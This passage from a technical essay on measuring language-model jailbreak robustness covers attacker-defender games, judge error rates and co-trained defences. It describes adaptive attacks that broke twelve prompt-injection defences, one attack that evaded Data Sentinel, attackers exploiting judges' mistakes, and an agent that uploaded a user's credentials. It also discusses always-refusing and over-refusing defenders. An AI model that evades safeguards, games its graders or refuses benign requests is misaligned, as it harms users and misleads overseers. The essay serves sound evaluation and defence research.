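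With agents, the evaluator also has to decide how the user's original task counts. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, an older model correctly answered a question about Apple's accounts but also ran a command to upload the user's credentials. An agent that stopped work at the first odd sentence would never leak anything, but it would be useless, so Wallace and colleagues reward their defenders for both resisting the attack and completing the task. An evaluator could also count only attacks that leave the task intact, since a user is less likely to notice them. This is harder for the attacker, so the success rate will be the same or lower.

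### The game written out

These choices fit into one formula. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of harmful requests and $x$ a request drawn from it. The attacker turns $x$ into an attack $a$ with probability $A(a \mid x)$, and the defender, with all its filters and settings, gives the reply $y$ with probability $D(y \mid a)$. The judge's score $J(x,y)$ lies between 0 and 1. The attacker's success rate is then

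$$\text{ASR}(A,D) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\; a\sim A(\cdot\mid x),\; y\sim D(\cdot\mid a)}\big[J(x,y)\big]$$

In a conversation of several turns, $a$ and $y$ are sequences of messages, and the attacker chooses each of its messages after seeing the replies so far. The judge compares the reply with the original request $x$, so the attacker should gain nothing by substituting an easier request. Paulus and colleagues guard against this with a separate rule that an attack which changes the request's meaning always loses to one that doesn't.

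The worst-case vulnerability is the supremum of this rate over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of allowed attackers:

$$V(D) = \sup_{A\in\mathcal{A}} \text{ASR}(A,D)$$

A supremum is the smallest number that no member of the set exceeds. It equals the maximum if a best attacker exists, but there may not be one. For instance, if prompts can be any length, each longer prompt might do slightly better than the last.

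### Why evaluators measure only the attacker's side

If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of allowed defenders, NashConv for this game is

$$\text{NashConv}(A,D) = \underbrace{V(D) - \text{ASR}(A,D)}_{\text{attacker's possible gain}} + \underbrace{\text{ASR}(A,D) - \inf_{D'\in\mathcal{D}}\text{ASR}(A,D')}_{\text{defender's possible gain}}$$

where the infimum is the lowest success rate to which any allowed defender could hold this attacker. Training a new attacker against a frozen model helps to estimate $V(D)$, and language-model evaluations usually stop there.

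If the game allows a model that refuses everything, the infimum is 0 for every attacker, so NashConv is simply $V(D)$. The defender's side affects NashConv only if the game requires some helpfulness. Liu and colleagues add this requirement in an appendix, where they allow only defenders that don't refuse benign requests. But a best response to a given attacker is then a new language model that resists this attacker as well as any helpful model could. Training one takes far more resources than training an attacker, and there is no way to confirm that it is the best. *MAGIC* describes computing an exact equilibrium for large language models as generally intractable. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) is an early exception to the one-sided approach. It optimizes both sides and tries to reduce exploitability until they approach an equilibrium.

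Demanding helpfulness also makes the value of the game unknown. Measured as a success rate, with the defender committing first, the value is

$$v^* = \inf_{D'\in\mathcal{D}} V(D')$$

or the lowest worst-case vulnerability that any sufficiently helpful model could have. The exploitability of $D$ is $V(D) - v^*$. Suppose the best attacker succeeds on 30% of requests. If some equally helpful model could hold every attacker to 5%, the exploitability is 25 percentage points and most of the vulnerability is avoidable. If no helpful model could do better than 28%, the exploitability is only 2 points. The raw success rate is the same in both cases. An evaluator who measures only the attacker's side also doesn't learn how easily a new defender could adapt to the attacker found.

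Comparisons between models are more reliable, because $v^*$ is the same for every defender in the same game. The best attacker's success rate against a model equals the model's exploitability plus a constant, so the difference between two models' rates is the difference between their exploitabilities. This holds only if the requests, judge, allowed attackers and required helpfulness are the same for both models, and the payoff counts only harmful success. Liu and colleagues' training doesn't meet the payoff condition, because the attacker also wins by provoking refusals of benign requests. The attackers must also be true best responses. If training misses 5 points of one model's vulnerability and 20 of another's, it can rank the models in the wrong order.

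### A model that always refuses

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) examines the game behind Liu and colleagues' safety theorem, in which an unsafe reply scores −1, a safe reply scores at least 0 and a refusal scores exactly 0. A defender that always refuses and an attacker that sends only malicious prompts, to which no safe reply can score above 0, form a Nash equilibrium. The attacker can't gain by changing its prompts, because every refusal scores 0. The defender can't gain by answering, because an answer would score at most 0 and could score −1.

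The same attacker is also in equilibrium with an ideal defender, which handles malicious prompts safely and answers everything else as helpfully as possible. Both defenders score 0 because this attacker never sends a prompt to which they would respond differently. Reaching equilibrium in this game therefore doesn't guarantee a useful model.

The argument depends on the attacker sending only malicious prompts. If half of the prompts were benign and a good answer to one scored 1, always refusing would still score 0, but refusing only the malicious half and answering the rest well would average 0.5. La Malfa and colleagues prove that if the attacker shifts a fraction $\delta$ of its probability onto other prompts, a defender can gain at most $2\delta$ by not always refusing. This fraction is far from small in Liu and colleagues' training, where half of the starting prompts are benign and the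 defender loses points for refusing benign requests. The always-refuse result therefore applies to the idealised game in their theorem, not to the rewards they trained with.

*MAGIC* addresses a different weakness in the same theorem. Suppose a prompt draws a helpful reply worth 1 six times in ten and an unsafe reply worth -1 the other four times. The defender's average is +0.2, so an attacker that can hold it to 0 with other prompts would do worse by sending this one, and a Nash equilibrium can leave the flaw in place. *MAGIC* uses a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender has to reply as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. A success rate doesn't have this problem, because helpful replies don't offset unsafe ones, and the prompt would count as having a 40% chance of success.

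A system that refuses every request still gets a perfect score, so evaluators need to report, alongside the exploitability estimate, how often the same frozen system, with the same filters and settings, answers benign requests helpfully. Some of these requests should look harmful at first glance, like Paulus and colleagues' example of asking how to kill a Linux process.

Their results for Llama 3.1 8B show why both figures are necessary. Liu and colleagues' training reduced TAP's success rate from 49.0% to 34.5%, but it also reduced the share of benign requests the model answered, from 98.8% to 72.8% on WildJailbreak and from 84.4% to 75.6% on XSTest. Paulus and colleagues' own training reduced TAP's success rate to 12.8%. Their model answered only 69.9% of the benign requests in WildJailbreak, but 88.0% of those in XSTest, more than the original model did. Someone who saw only the XSTest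 result would have concluded that the training did not make the model answer fewer benign requests.

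## Checking the judge that scores the attacks

An attacker trained to maximize its success rate is actually trained to maximize the judge's score, including any part of the score that is wrong. The judge produces a false positive when it marks a harmless reply as a successful attack, and a false negative when it misses a harmful one.

False negatives make an attacker look weaker than it is. The measured success rate is still a lower bound on worst-case vulnerability, but a looser one. False negatives can also weaken the attacker, because it gets no reward for harmful replies that the judge always misses, so training doesn't push it to elicit more of them. *ADVERSA* (2026), which tests models over many turns of conversation, warns that judges with safety training may undercount successes.

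False positives invalidate the lower bound. A model that refuses everything has a true vulnerability of 0, but if the judge wrongly flags 3% of refusals, any attacker will score 3% against it. With 50 attempts per request and independent errors, the attacker will appear to succeed on $1-0.97^{50}$, or 78%, of requests. Some judges do flag refusals. In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 34 replies from a Llama 3 model that a human annotator had not counted as successes. Of these, 32 looked like refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

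A judge can also score the same reply differently from run to run, so an attacker that makes repeated attempts has another way to score a success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a success rate as a property of the attacker, the defender and the judge together.

### Correcting for known error rates

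If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra removes their effect. Let $t$ be the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful replies it flags) and $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of harmless replies it flags). The observed success rate is

$$p_{\text{obs}} = t\,p_{\text{true}} + f\,(1-p_{\text{true}})$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$p_{\text{true}} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - f}{t - f}$$

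Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 3% false-positive rate marks 6% of attacks as successful. The true success rate is then (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 3.4%, and nearly half of the apparent successes are false positives.

In practice, people estimate the error rates by labelling a calibration set of replies, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the 6% came from 1,000 attacks and the error rates from 200 harmful and 200 harmless replies, their 95% interval would run from 0 to about 6%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, because almost all the replies are harmless. Their rule for dividing up the labelling would call for almost nine harmless replies per harmful one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge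 Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the judge flags harmful replies only slightly more often than harmless ones.

### When the attacker has learned the judge's mistakes

Lee and colleagues' method still works if harmful replies are more common in the test than in the calibration set. But it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both, and an optimized attacker can make them differ.

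Suppose the judge has the error rates above on ordinary replies, but wrongly marks 40% of the harmless replies the attacker draws out as harmful. If the attacker truly succeeds on 2% of requests, the measured success rate will be 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.98, or 41%. Correcting this with the false-positive rate for ordinary replies gives 44%, which is even less accurate, while correcting it with the 40% rate gives 2%. The calibration set therefore has to contain replies to the attacker under test.

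*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how badly judges can do on replies to attacks. The study ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models and screened the replies with one judge. People then rated 6,642 of the replies it flagged and considered only 1,437 harmful. That is 22%, which the paper's text mistakenly gives as the share of harmless replies. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Judges would do better on a full set of replies, because the screening had removed most of the plain refusals, but a success rate counts the flagged replies.

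The study also found that human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks were optimized further. One attack, Best-of-N, was not designed to fool judges, but it tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a prompt, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

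Nasr and colleagues point out that automatic raters are also machine-learning models, so they are vulnerable to adversarial inputs and to reward hacking, where an attack raises the score without achieving the goal. They checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring. This makes their high success rates more convincing than similar figures from an unchecked judge.

In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) also found false wins when they trained an attacker against safeguards for financial services. Their judge, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, sometimes credited the attacker for the wrong kind of bad behaviour. As a made-up example, the attacker's goal might be to get a cake recipe, but the judge credits it with a win when the defender leaks someone's phone number. The researchers selected 274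 credited wins in which the judge's explanation suggested such a mix-up. One researcher reviewed all 274 and found that the attacker had not achieved its goal in any of them. Because the team selected wins that looked like errors, the count doesn't show how common such errors are or whether the attacker had learned to cause them.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a clearer case of learned exploitation, from outside safety testing. The judge in an automatic prompt optimizer favoured certain keywords, and the optimizer began wrapping every explanation in boilerplate full of them. The same paper reports that a judge agreed with people 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

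### Rising success with falling quality

A binary success rate can also mislead by giving a vague, useless answer the same credit as a dangerous one. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained an attacker and a defender in alternation for three rounds and measured both the attacker's raw success rate and the quality of what it obtained. The raw rate counts every reply that isn't a refusal. The quality measure is StrongREJECT, which rates how convincing ($c$) and how specific ($s$) a reply is, each from 1 to 5, and combines them as

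$$\text{SR} = (1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Dividing the average StrongREJECT score by the raw success rate gives the average quality of the replies that weren't refusals.

| Round | Raw success rate | StrongREJECT score | Average quality when not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

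The StrongREJECT score fell by more than half, although the raw rate alone would suggest that the defender was becoming more vulnerable. Markasserithodi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the attacker could no longer get past the defender while keeping the original request intact.

The defender changed every round, so these figures don't show an attacker gradually learning one judge's mistakes. The StrongREJECT score is also not an independent check, because the attacker's training reward multiplied the same ratings of refusal, convincingness and specificity by a second judge's rating of how fully the reply met the original request. The second judge's ratings correlated well with human ratings (0.84) on 100 replies from base models, human writers and synthetic generation, but none of these were replies to the trained attacker.

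### Comparing success rates scored by different judges

Wan and colleagues ran GCG on two Llama models and applied each of eight judges to the resulting 1,040 replies. The human annotator counted 48 of the replies as successes. The table shows four of the judges.

| Judge | Missed successes (of 48) | False positives (of 992) | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
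| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |
| Human annotator | – | – | 4.6% |

OpenAI Moderation misses 35 of the 48 successful attacks but wrongly counts about as many failed attacks as successes, so its overall success rate is within a percentage point of the human figure. A plausible overall rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge classifies individual attacks correctly.

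The errors also differed between the two models. OpenAI Moderation gave success rates of 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, while the HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%. The human labels showed little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The success rate also depends on the cut-off. When one judge scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, but counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

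Some of this disagreement is about what harm means. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 once wrote an absurd story about pirates. Two judges flagged it as violent, while two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that even when two studies define success in the same way, their success rates can be compared only if both measure it validly. Using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee that. In their example, attacks truly succeed half of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On one system, the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16%, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the other, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured success rate is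 60%. They cite a real case in which two judges often flagged safe replies from Claude 2.1 but rarely made that mistake with other models. Evaluators who compare models or attacks should therefore report the judge's error rates separately for each.

### Separate judges, rubrics and human checks

The simplest protection is to train the attacker with one judge and compute the final score with another. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses its final judge only for evaluation, and *ADVERSA* never shows its judges' scores to the attacker. The separation is lost if evaluators try many attackers and keep the one that the final judge scores highest.

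A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the attack that submits the most promising of many replies, and success fell only modestly when a separate scorer, instead of the final judge, picked the reply. This small drop may not be reassuring, because the scorer and the judge in the original attack had the same kind of training on similar data and may share errors. Voting among judges has the same weakness. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests but were wrong.

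Scoring the attacks with a second judge also doesn't correct the attacker's training. If the attacker spent its training learning to fool the first judge, its success rate under the second judge may be low and accurate, but that doesn't show that the defender is robust. The evaluator has to fix the first judge and train the attacker again.

Graded rubrics, which Anthropic also used in its jailbreak bounty, give less credit to empty answers, but someone who knows the subject well enough has to write them and choose the passing score. Evaluators can instead compare the reply with an answer to the same request from a version of the model without safety training. The comparison shows how much of the available help the attacker obtained, and it reveals attacks that get past the safeguards only by making the model incoherent. This method requires access to a model without safety training, which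 outsiders often lack, and it produces harmful text to use as the standard. If that model answers poorly, the standard is too low.

For some goals, a program can check success directly, such as whether an agent sent the forbidden email. In one task, Liu, Kemik and colleagues had the attacker hide a specific piece of personal data from a detector. The attacker could cheat by leaving the data out, so a program checks that it is there. Exact matching would reject some valid disguises, such as data written in unusual characters. One looser checker missed 19% of the values that were present and accepted 5% of those that were absent. The researchers also give no reward when the defender's reply is empty or the judge's output is unreadable, so that a software failure can't count as a successful attack.

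The most direct check is for people to review the final attacker's own results, starting with the flagged replies. In the example with 6% observed success, 1,000 attacks would produce 60 flagged replies, few enough for people to read. Reviewers would confirm about 31 of them, or 3.1% of the attacks. Apart from sampling error, this is a valid lower bound again, because the false positives have been removed. It is slightly below the true 3.4% because the judge missed a few successes. Finding those would take much more work, since only three or four of the 940 unflagged replies would be harmful.

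Human labels also contain errors. Three researchers rated the 100 examples used to check the judge in *CHASE*, and their pairwise agreement ranged from 0.47 to 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can't verify a claim about an unfamiliar country may accept a fabrication as plausible. They recommend reporting the annotators' relevant expertise along with the judge's prompt, version and cut-off.

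## Why the attacker from the defender's own training is not enough

Even a perfect judge can score only the attacks that are tried on the defender. Developers who train a defender against an attacker still have that attacker afterward, and testing the finished model with it takes almost no extra work. Its success rate, like any other attacker's, is a lower bound on worst-case vulnerability. But the bound is likely to be loose, because the defender was trained to resist this particular attacker.

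### How a vulnerable defender can look safe

A fixed set of attack prompts is a weak test because nobody optimized the prompts against the defender in question. Paulus and colleagues tested their Qwen defender on HarmBench prompts that other researchers had optimized against other models. These succeeded 4.7% of the time, compared with 31.6% for the original Qwen model. Judging by these fixed prompts, their training cut vulnerability almost sevenfold. Judging by the GCG results given earlier, 25.3% against 61.6%, it cut it by a factor of about two and a half. (A change of judge may explain some of the difference.)

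A defender can also overfit to the attacks it trains on. Liu and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-14B against a fixed set of attacks and another with Self-RedTeam, their method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The fixed-attack version soon gave harmless replies to nearly all of its training attacks. But adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset still succeeded against it 51.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the Self-RedTeam version and 74.2% for the original model. Adding Self-RedTeam's fine-tuning on harmless prompts to the fixed-attack training lowered the attack success rate only to 50.5%.

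Training against an attacker that keeps changing therefore seems to help, but it can lead to cycling. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player always plays rock at first. Its opponent learns to play paper, so the player switches to scissors, the opponent switches to rock, and so on. If training stops just after the player switches, the player beats its training opponent in every game but would lose every game to a best response. Similarly, a language model could learn to resist the newest attacks while becoming vulnerable again to older ones.

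Testing the final defender against saved copies of earlier attackers would reveal this. *MAGIC* includes such a test, pairing attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 320 HarmBench requests. The attacker improved early, the defender then adapted, and the results levelled off. *MAGIC* interprets this as the game reaching an equilibrium.

Results also level off when an attacker stops learning. *MAGIC* trains both sides with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several attacks on the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the defender refuses every attack in the group, they all get the same score, and the attacker can't learn which came closest to working. With groups of four, as in *MAGIC*, and a 1% chance of success per attack, this happens in $0.99^4$, or 96%, of groups. The attacker may then stay at a 1% success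 rate even if much better attacks exist. *Learning to Attack and Defend* trains its attacker alone before co-training begins, partly to prevent the defender from dominating in this way.

### Exploitability within a population

One way to guard against cycling is to keep a population of attackers and test the defender against all of them. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the population and $\mathcal{A}$ the full set of attackers that the threat model allows, then

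$$V_{\mathcal{P}}(D) = \max_{A\in\mathcal{P}} \text{ASR}(A,D) \;\le\; \sup_{A\in\mathcal{A}} \text{ASR}(A,D) = V(D)$$

The left-hand side is the defender's vulnerability to that population, and it can be far below the right-hand side. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players can choose only rock or paper. In equilibrium both always play paper, because switching to rock would lose, so NashConv in this restricted game is 0. In the full game, either player could gain 1 by switching to scissors, so the same policies have a NashConv of 2.

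Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Game*, applied this population approach to language models. Their algorithm, which builds on the work of Lanctot and colleagues, keeps one population of attackers and one of defenders. In each round it does the following:

1. It estimates the payoff for each pairing of an attacker with a defender.
2. It computes an approximate equilibrium of the resulting table, which gives each side a mixture of the models in its population.
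3. It uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against the mixture of defenders, and a new defender against the mixture of attackers.
4. It adds the new models to the populations.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, a single round would add scissors, and the population would then contain every possible move. A population of language models can never be complete in this sense.

Ma and colleagues report that exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 rounds, and conclude that they reached an approximate equilibrium. They define exploitability as the undivided NashConv sum, but their formula leaves unclear which alternative policies the maximum covers. Their pseudocode computes it for combinations of policies from the two populations, which suggests the alternatives come from those populations too. If so, an exact equilibrium of the table would have zero NashConv in every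 round, so the reported figures probably reflect approximate equilibria or include each round's newly trained models.

In either case, the algorithm compares against models it produced itself, because nobody can compute the maximum over all possible language models. The fall to 0.8 shows that the two sides were finding fewer ways to improve against each other. It doesn't limit what an attacker could achieve with a larger model, a different training method or gradient-based search. The figure also adds the attacker's possible gain to the defender's, so it doesn't measure the defender's vulnerability alone.

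### Co-trained attackers against their own defenders

*MAGIC* directly compares a co-trained attacker with an untrained one. Each attacker rewrote each of 600 harmful requests once, and GPT-4o judged the defenders' replies. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Defender | Untrained Qwen2.5-7B attacker | MAGIC attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0 | 35.8 |
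| Mistral 7B | 46.8 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7 | 31.3 |
| MAGIC defender | 10.5 | 9.0 |

The trained attacker is clearly better against the first four defenders, so training made it stronger in general. Against the defender it trained with, it has no advantage. The difference in the last row is nine requests out of 600, too few to show that the trained attacker is worse. *MAGIC* attributes the lost advantage to the defender having trained on this attacker's style of rewriting.

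Other attacks did much better against the same defender. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of attack strategies and reuses them, succeeded on 54.7% of HarmBench requests. X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 85.4% of a smaller set when allowed ten strategies per request. These attacks used different requests and more attempts, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 9.0%. Still, someone who saw only the co-trained attacker's result would greatly underestimate how exploitable this defender is.

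Paulus and colleagues found a similar pattern with their method, AdvGame, which trains separate attacker and defender models. They allowed the attacker ten prompts per request and counted a success if any of them worked. The attacker succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original Qwen model, 40.9% against Liu and colleagues' Qwen defender and 11.3% against AdvGame's own defender. GCG succeeded against AdvGame's defender more than twice as often as AdvGame's attacker did, though GCG isn't limited to the readable attacks that AdvGame was designed to resist.

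### When attacker and defender share weights

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker and defender are the same network with different instructions. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this weakens the attacker. Let $a$ be the attack prompt, $y$ the reply and $r$ the defender's reward, which is negative if the reply is unsafe. A combined training step moves the shared weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid a) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\big)\Big]$$

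The first term is the defender's update and the second is the attacker's. If the attack succeeds, $r$ is negative, so the step makes the attack prompt more likely and the unsafe reply less likely. If the defender's reply is safe and earns a positive reward, the step makes that reply more likely and the prompt less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model therefore drifts toward agreeing with itself, avoiding prompts it already handles well instead of finding stronger attacks.

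A separate attacker would also learn to avoid prompts that fail, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on shared weights. The effect specific to sharing is that a defender update changes the attacker as well. To a first approximation, if $J_A$ and $J_D$ are the two sides' objectives and $\eta$ is the size of the step, a defender update changes the attacker's objective by

$$\eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta J_A,\, \nabla_\theta J_D\rangle$$

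This is negative when the two gradients point in opposing directions, and training the defender then makes the attacker worse. But it can also be positive or close to zero, so the derivation shows that interference is possible but not how large it is in practice.

La Malfa and colleagues tested the idea by freezing the base model and giving each role its own adapter, a small set of additional trainable weights. Against the original Qwen models, attackers with their own adapters succeeded on 35% of 100 requests at 3 billion parameters and 24% at 7 billion, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam attackers. In cross-play, where each method's attacker faces the other's defender, the adapter attackers succeeded on 17% and 18% of requests, and the Self-RedTeam attackers on 6% at both sizes.

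The comparison on the original models is better evidence of attacker strength than cross-play, because both attackers face the same defender. In cross-play, a low success rate could mean a weak attacker or a strong defender. The stronger attackers did not always lead to safer defenders. At 14 billion parameters, attacks succeeded less often against the Self-RedTeam defender than against the adapter defender on four of five benchmarks.

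Giving an attacker separate weights does not make it equivalent to a newly trained one. The adapter attackers still trained alongside a defender that was adapting to them, and AdvGame's attacker lost most of its effectiveness against the defender it trained with, even though the two shared no weights.

### What the co-training papers use as their final test

Liu and colleagues test Self-RedTeam on eleven fixed evaluations and with X-Teaming, PAIR and AutoDAN, which searches for prompts by mutating and recombining earlier ones. Paulus and colleagues test AdvGame on fixed prompts, with PAIR, TAP and GCG, and with its own co-trained attacker. *Learning to Attack and Defend* tests the defender from its co-training method, AdvGRPO, on standard benchmarks such as HarmBench and WildJailbreak. *MAGIC* tests its defender on benchmarks and with X-Teaming and several search attacks.

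None of these tests trains a new attacker model against the finished defender. The searches adapt to the defender, so they count as fresh attackers, but they generally start over for each request and can't learn about the defender across requests as a trained attacker can. Their strength also depends on their settings. *MAGIC* ran PAIR and TAP for only three iterations, and GCG for 50 steps with 128 candidates each, a fortieth of the candidates in the usual 500 steps with 512 each.

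The results suggest this was too little. Against the MAGIC version of Qwen2.5-7B, GCG succeeded on 11.3% of requests, but sending the requests unchanged succeeded on 13.4%. An attacker that may send any prompt can always send the original request, so the best attacker can't do worse than that. When an attack falls below this baseline, an evaluator should suspect that the attack is weak before concluding that the defender is robust.

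Training a fresh attacker is practical. Liu, Kemik and colleagues trained one in 2026 against the financial-services safeguards they were testing. They found false wins, however, so the attacker's success rate still needs checking.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues provide the broadest evidence of how finished defences perform against new attacks optimized to break them. In October 2025 they reported on twelve defences, most of which had developers who originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues roughly followed the original evaluation and chose the attacks they thought most likely to work.

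All their attacks work in a loop that proposes candidates, scores them, selects the most promising and updates the method that proposes the next ones. In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model with no safety training proposes an attack, receives the defended system's output and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. The best score counts as the result. The attacker runs 32 of these sessions for each example, and GRPO updates its weights. It also receives the methodology section of the paper describing the defence. The search version uses a language model to modify earlier attacks, without updating that model's weights.

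| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradients | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attack examples | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
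| StruQ | Trains the model on attack examples | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Search | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Compares two runs of an agent | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

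The attack success rate against the twelfth, Meta SecAlign, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues also ran the AgentDojo benchmark's fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and these succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The defences were the same in both tests, so the rise to over 95% came from the attacks. Contestants attacking by hand also broke every defence they faced.

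Data Sentinel is especially relevant to co-training because its developers used a minimax objective to train the detector to catch adaptive attacks. The detector instructs a language model to repeat a hidden key and ignore the input being checked. If the model fails to repeat the key, the detector flags the input as a prompt injection. The developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, including ones from GCG. Nasr and colleagues' attacker had to evade the detector and make the target model do a different task, such as detecting spam instead of judging sentiment. The attacker evaded the detector in every case, and the target model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence.

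An evaluator who had stopped training the attacker before its scores began to improve would have reported that Data Sentinel was robust. The attacker's early attempts were simple, and all of them failed with similarly poor scores. Midway through training, it found a few partial successes, refined them quickly and settled on an attack that worked.

Nasr and colleagues caution that their success rates aren't comparable across defences, because the benchmarks differ. The twelve defences they tested did not include MAGIC, AdvGame, AdvGRPO or Self-RedTeam, so the study doesn't measure how those defenders would fare. It does show that training with an adaptive attack in mind does not guarantee robustness against a new attacker. Nasr and colleagues also note that in image classification, adversarial training brought meaningful robustness only when it optimized attacks inside the training loop, and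 only against the types of attack used there.

### What attackers trained alone do worse

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found that attackers trained alone against a single frozen defender were stronger against it, but narrower and less effective against other defenders.

Liu and colleagues found similar narrowness when they trained an attacker against a fixed model. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the Self-RedTeam attacker's. The fixed-defender attacker kept a high success rate, but only about 60% of its rewritten prompts kept the original request's harmful or benign label, so some of its wins may have come from changing the request.

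The drift is a serious problem for an exploitability estimate unless the judge scores every reply against the original request. Narrowness matters less, because even the best response can be narrow. Against the rock-heavy player in the first section, it is to play paper every time. A narrow attacker still gives a valid lower bound, and if it succeeds on most requests, the defender is highly exploitable. But a low success rate is hard to interpret, because the attacker may have settled on a mediocre tactic before trying a better one. A narrow attacker also provides little evidence of whether the defender would remain vulnerable after its developers fixed the weakness it exploits.

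An attacker that writes varied prompts isn't necessarily a strong one. *MAGIC* makes this point by measuring attackers on their success against defenders rather than on how varied their prompts are.

### Where to start the new attacker

An evaluator can start training from an ordinary language model or from the co-trained attacker. The co-trained attacker can already follow the required format and write attacks, whereas an ordinary model may refuse to write them. *MAGIC* found that Llama 3.1 8B often refused to rewrite harmful requests, and Paulus and colleagues replaced it with a version whose refusals had been removed. Most of Tseng and colleagues' attackers in Go also started from an existing attacker.

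A co-trained attacker starts with habits that the defender has learned to resist. The MAGIC attacker did no better against its own defender than an untrained model, so starting from it may give little advantage against that defender. A co-trained attacker may also have settled on a few tactics by the end of co-training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* found that GRPO tended to reduce the variety of attacks, and that two techniques intended to prevent this didn't solve the problem. An attacker that rarely tries new tactics is unlikely to find weaknesses it missed during co-training.

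A good compromise is to start from a model that can write attacks but has never trained against the defender or its earlier versions. This could be a model with its refusals removed, one fine-tuned on examples of attacks, an attacker trained against an unrelated model, or a checkpoint saved before co-training began. The last option resembles the Go attacker that started from an early network and still learned to beat the nine-round program in most games.

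If an evaluator can do only one run, this independent start is the better choice for a co-trained defender, since the developer will usually already have results from the co-trained attacker. An evaluator should run both when the first produces a low success rate and the developer wants to claim the model is robust. Both are also worth running when real adversaries could obtain the co-trained attacker, for instance because its developers published the weights. If the first run already succeeds on most requests, a second adds little evidence that the model is vulnerable. When comparing two defenders, an evaluator should test each against both kinds of attacker with the same budget.

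The evaluator should report the higher of the two success rates, because the defender is at least as vulnerable as its most successful attacker shows. Averaging them would let a failed training run make the model look safer. If the independent attacker succeeded 31% of the time and the co-trained one 12%, the average would be 21.5%, which understates what the independent attacker achieved. Picking the higher of two noisy results tends to overstate the success rate slightly, so the evaluator should choose the better attacker on one set of requests and measure its success rate on another.

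## Searching for an attack on each request

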